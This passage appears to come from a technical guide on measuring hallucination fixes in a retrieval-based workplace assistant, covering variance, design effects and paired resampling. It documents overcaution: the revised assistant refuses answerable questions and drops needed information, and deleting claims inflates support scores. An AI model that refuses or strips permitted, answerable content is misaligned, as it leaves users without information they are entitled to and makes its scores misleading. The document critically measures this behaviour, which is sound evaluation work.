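V is the variance across prompts in the true difference between the systems, and L₁ and L₂ are the variances due to chance within each system. For a pass-or-fail score, L is half the rate at which two runs disagree, or 0.06 for each system here. The total variance in the single-run comparison is 0.214, so V is 0.214 − 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.094. With five runs, the standard error drops from 2.3 to 1.7 points. If the average fall were still 8 points, the interval would be about 4.6 to 11.4. Even unlimited runs would leave a margin of 3 points, because the 400 prompts are only a sample of those that staff might ask.

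*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that random variation in each model's answers to the same question usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

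### Claims from the same answer

The operator could compare claims instead of whole answers. If answers average eight claims, the fresh prompts give 3,200 claims per system. These provide less information than 3,200 claims from separate answers would, because if the assistant retrieves the wrong policy, most of the claims in that answer may be unsupported.

The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

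Here m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between claims in the same answer. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the 3,200 claims are equivalent to about 1,330 independent ones.

Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the unsupported-claim rate from 10% to 7%. If claims were independent and the test ignored pairing, each system would need

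7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,350 claims

or about 170 answers. Multiplying by 2.4 gives about 3,250 claims, or 406 answers. Someone who forgot the correction would stop with fewer than half the answers needed.

A simple way to calculate the interval is to resample whole prompts many times, keeping each prompt's claims from both systems together, and see how much the difference varies. *MisleadQA* (2026) resamples groups of questions that share a source, using the same random draws for every model and condition so that the comparisons remain paired.

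The same problem arises when several prompts concern one document. If the 400 fresh prompts came from 100 documents, with four prompts each, and the differences for prompts from the same document had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the 8-point fall would widen to about 2.8 to 13.2 points. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, 8,830 responses to 350 prompts provided only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses.

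Even a weak correlation can be important if the groups are large. Kotawala compared two models on a test with about 860 questions per subject. With a correlation of only 0.036, telling the models apart required 13,621 questions instead of 432.

### What happened to the 60 repaired answers

An answer can pass because the assistant replaced an unsupported claim with a supported one, dropped the claim, or refused to answer. The judges reread the repaired answers, this time with the documents, and sort them by which of these happened.

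| Kind of repair | Answers | Good result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported answer | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Refusal | 22 | 6, because the documents had no answer | 16, because they did |
| Dropped the claim | 12 | 7, because it was an aside | 5, because the user needed it |
| Total | 60 | 39 | 21 |

The 21 repairs with missing information remove an unsupported claim but omit information that the documents contain. The judges also check the 252 prompts on which both systems passed. On 24 of them (about 10%), the new system refuses a question that the old one answered correctly.

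To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 280 of the old system's passing answers were good ones.

| What counts | Improved | Worsened | Net change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer without an unsupported claim | 60 | 28 | 8 points better | 3.5 to 12.5 better |
| Only repairs with a good result | 39 | 28 | 2.75 points better | 1.3 worse to 6.8 better |
| Also counting good answers lost to refusals | 39 | 52 | 3.25 points worse | 7.9 worse to 1.4 better |

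The new system gives 88 unsupported answers instead of 120, but it gives fewer good answers, 267 instead of 280. Its other 45 answers contain nothing unsupported but leave out information that was in the documents. This could still be a good trade-off for questions about safety rules, where an invented answer might be dangerous, but it is probably a bad one for routine questions about expenses.

Some benchmarks penalize needless refusals from the start. The judge prompt in *VAKRA* (2026) treats a statement that the document lacks the answer as a claim that passes only if it is true. Under that rule, the haulage assistant's failures would rise from 120 to 128, because 40 of the new system's refusals were needless.

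Deleting text is an easy way to improve a support score. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared ways of repairing 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting every claim that failed a support check lowered the share of answers judged to contain unsupported content by 39 points and kept 64% of the text. A method that tried to rewrite those claims before resorting to deletion lowered the share by 28 points and kept 80% of the text. One original claim said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". Only the date was unsupported, but deleting the claim also removed the possible prison term.

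A rewrite can also introduce an error. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) followed 59 confirmed errors through a system that checks and rewrites its own claims. The system corrected 38, weakened eight into more defensible statements, and replaced four with new errors. It also rewrote 15 correct claims into errors after the checker wrongly rejected them.

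The 26 supported answers need careful reading as well. In Mohammadi's test, most of the failures that remained after the instruction were answers that made a stronger claim than the source did. For example, the notes said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model asked about using one answered with a flat "No". Partial refusals are another borderline case. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, has a separate category for replies that decline and then answer anyway. Such a reply isn't a repair if the answer is unsupported.

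### The other four groups

| Group | Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Unsupported answers | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Ordinary traffic | Unsupported answers | 48 of 600 | 39 of 600 |
| Evidence removed | Unsupported answers | 58 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Legitimate inference | Correct answers | 81 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

Because of regression to the mean, the old system passes 27 of the 60 known failures on a new attempt and fails the other 33. The effect of the fix should therefore be measured as a drop from 33 failures to 18 (45%), not from 60 to 18 (70%).

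On ordinary traffic, the failure rate falls only from 8% to 6.5%. The new system repairs 25 answers and introduces 16 failures, so the interval for the change runs from 0.6 points worse to 3.6 points better. Reliably detecting a change this small would take about 2,400 prompts.

The instruction works very well when the evidence is missing, but it makes the assistant too literal. When asked whether a tanker can use Wenlow Bridge, the new system replies that the documents do not contain the answer. Overall, the new system loses 20 correct inferences and gains 5, a net drop of 15 points with an interval of about 6 to 24. This drop exceeds the plan's 5-point limit, so the operator does not keep the instruction in this form.

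A revised instruction could explicitly allow conclusions that follow from the documents. It could also borrow from Mohammadi's test, in which models were told to point out any part of a question the material did not cover and answer the rest. The operator would need to test the revision on new sets of fresh and inference prompts, because the results on the current sets had guided its wording.
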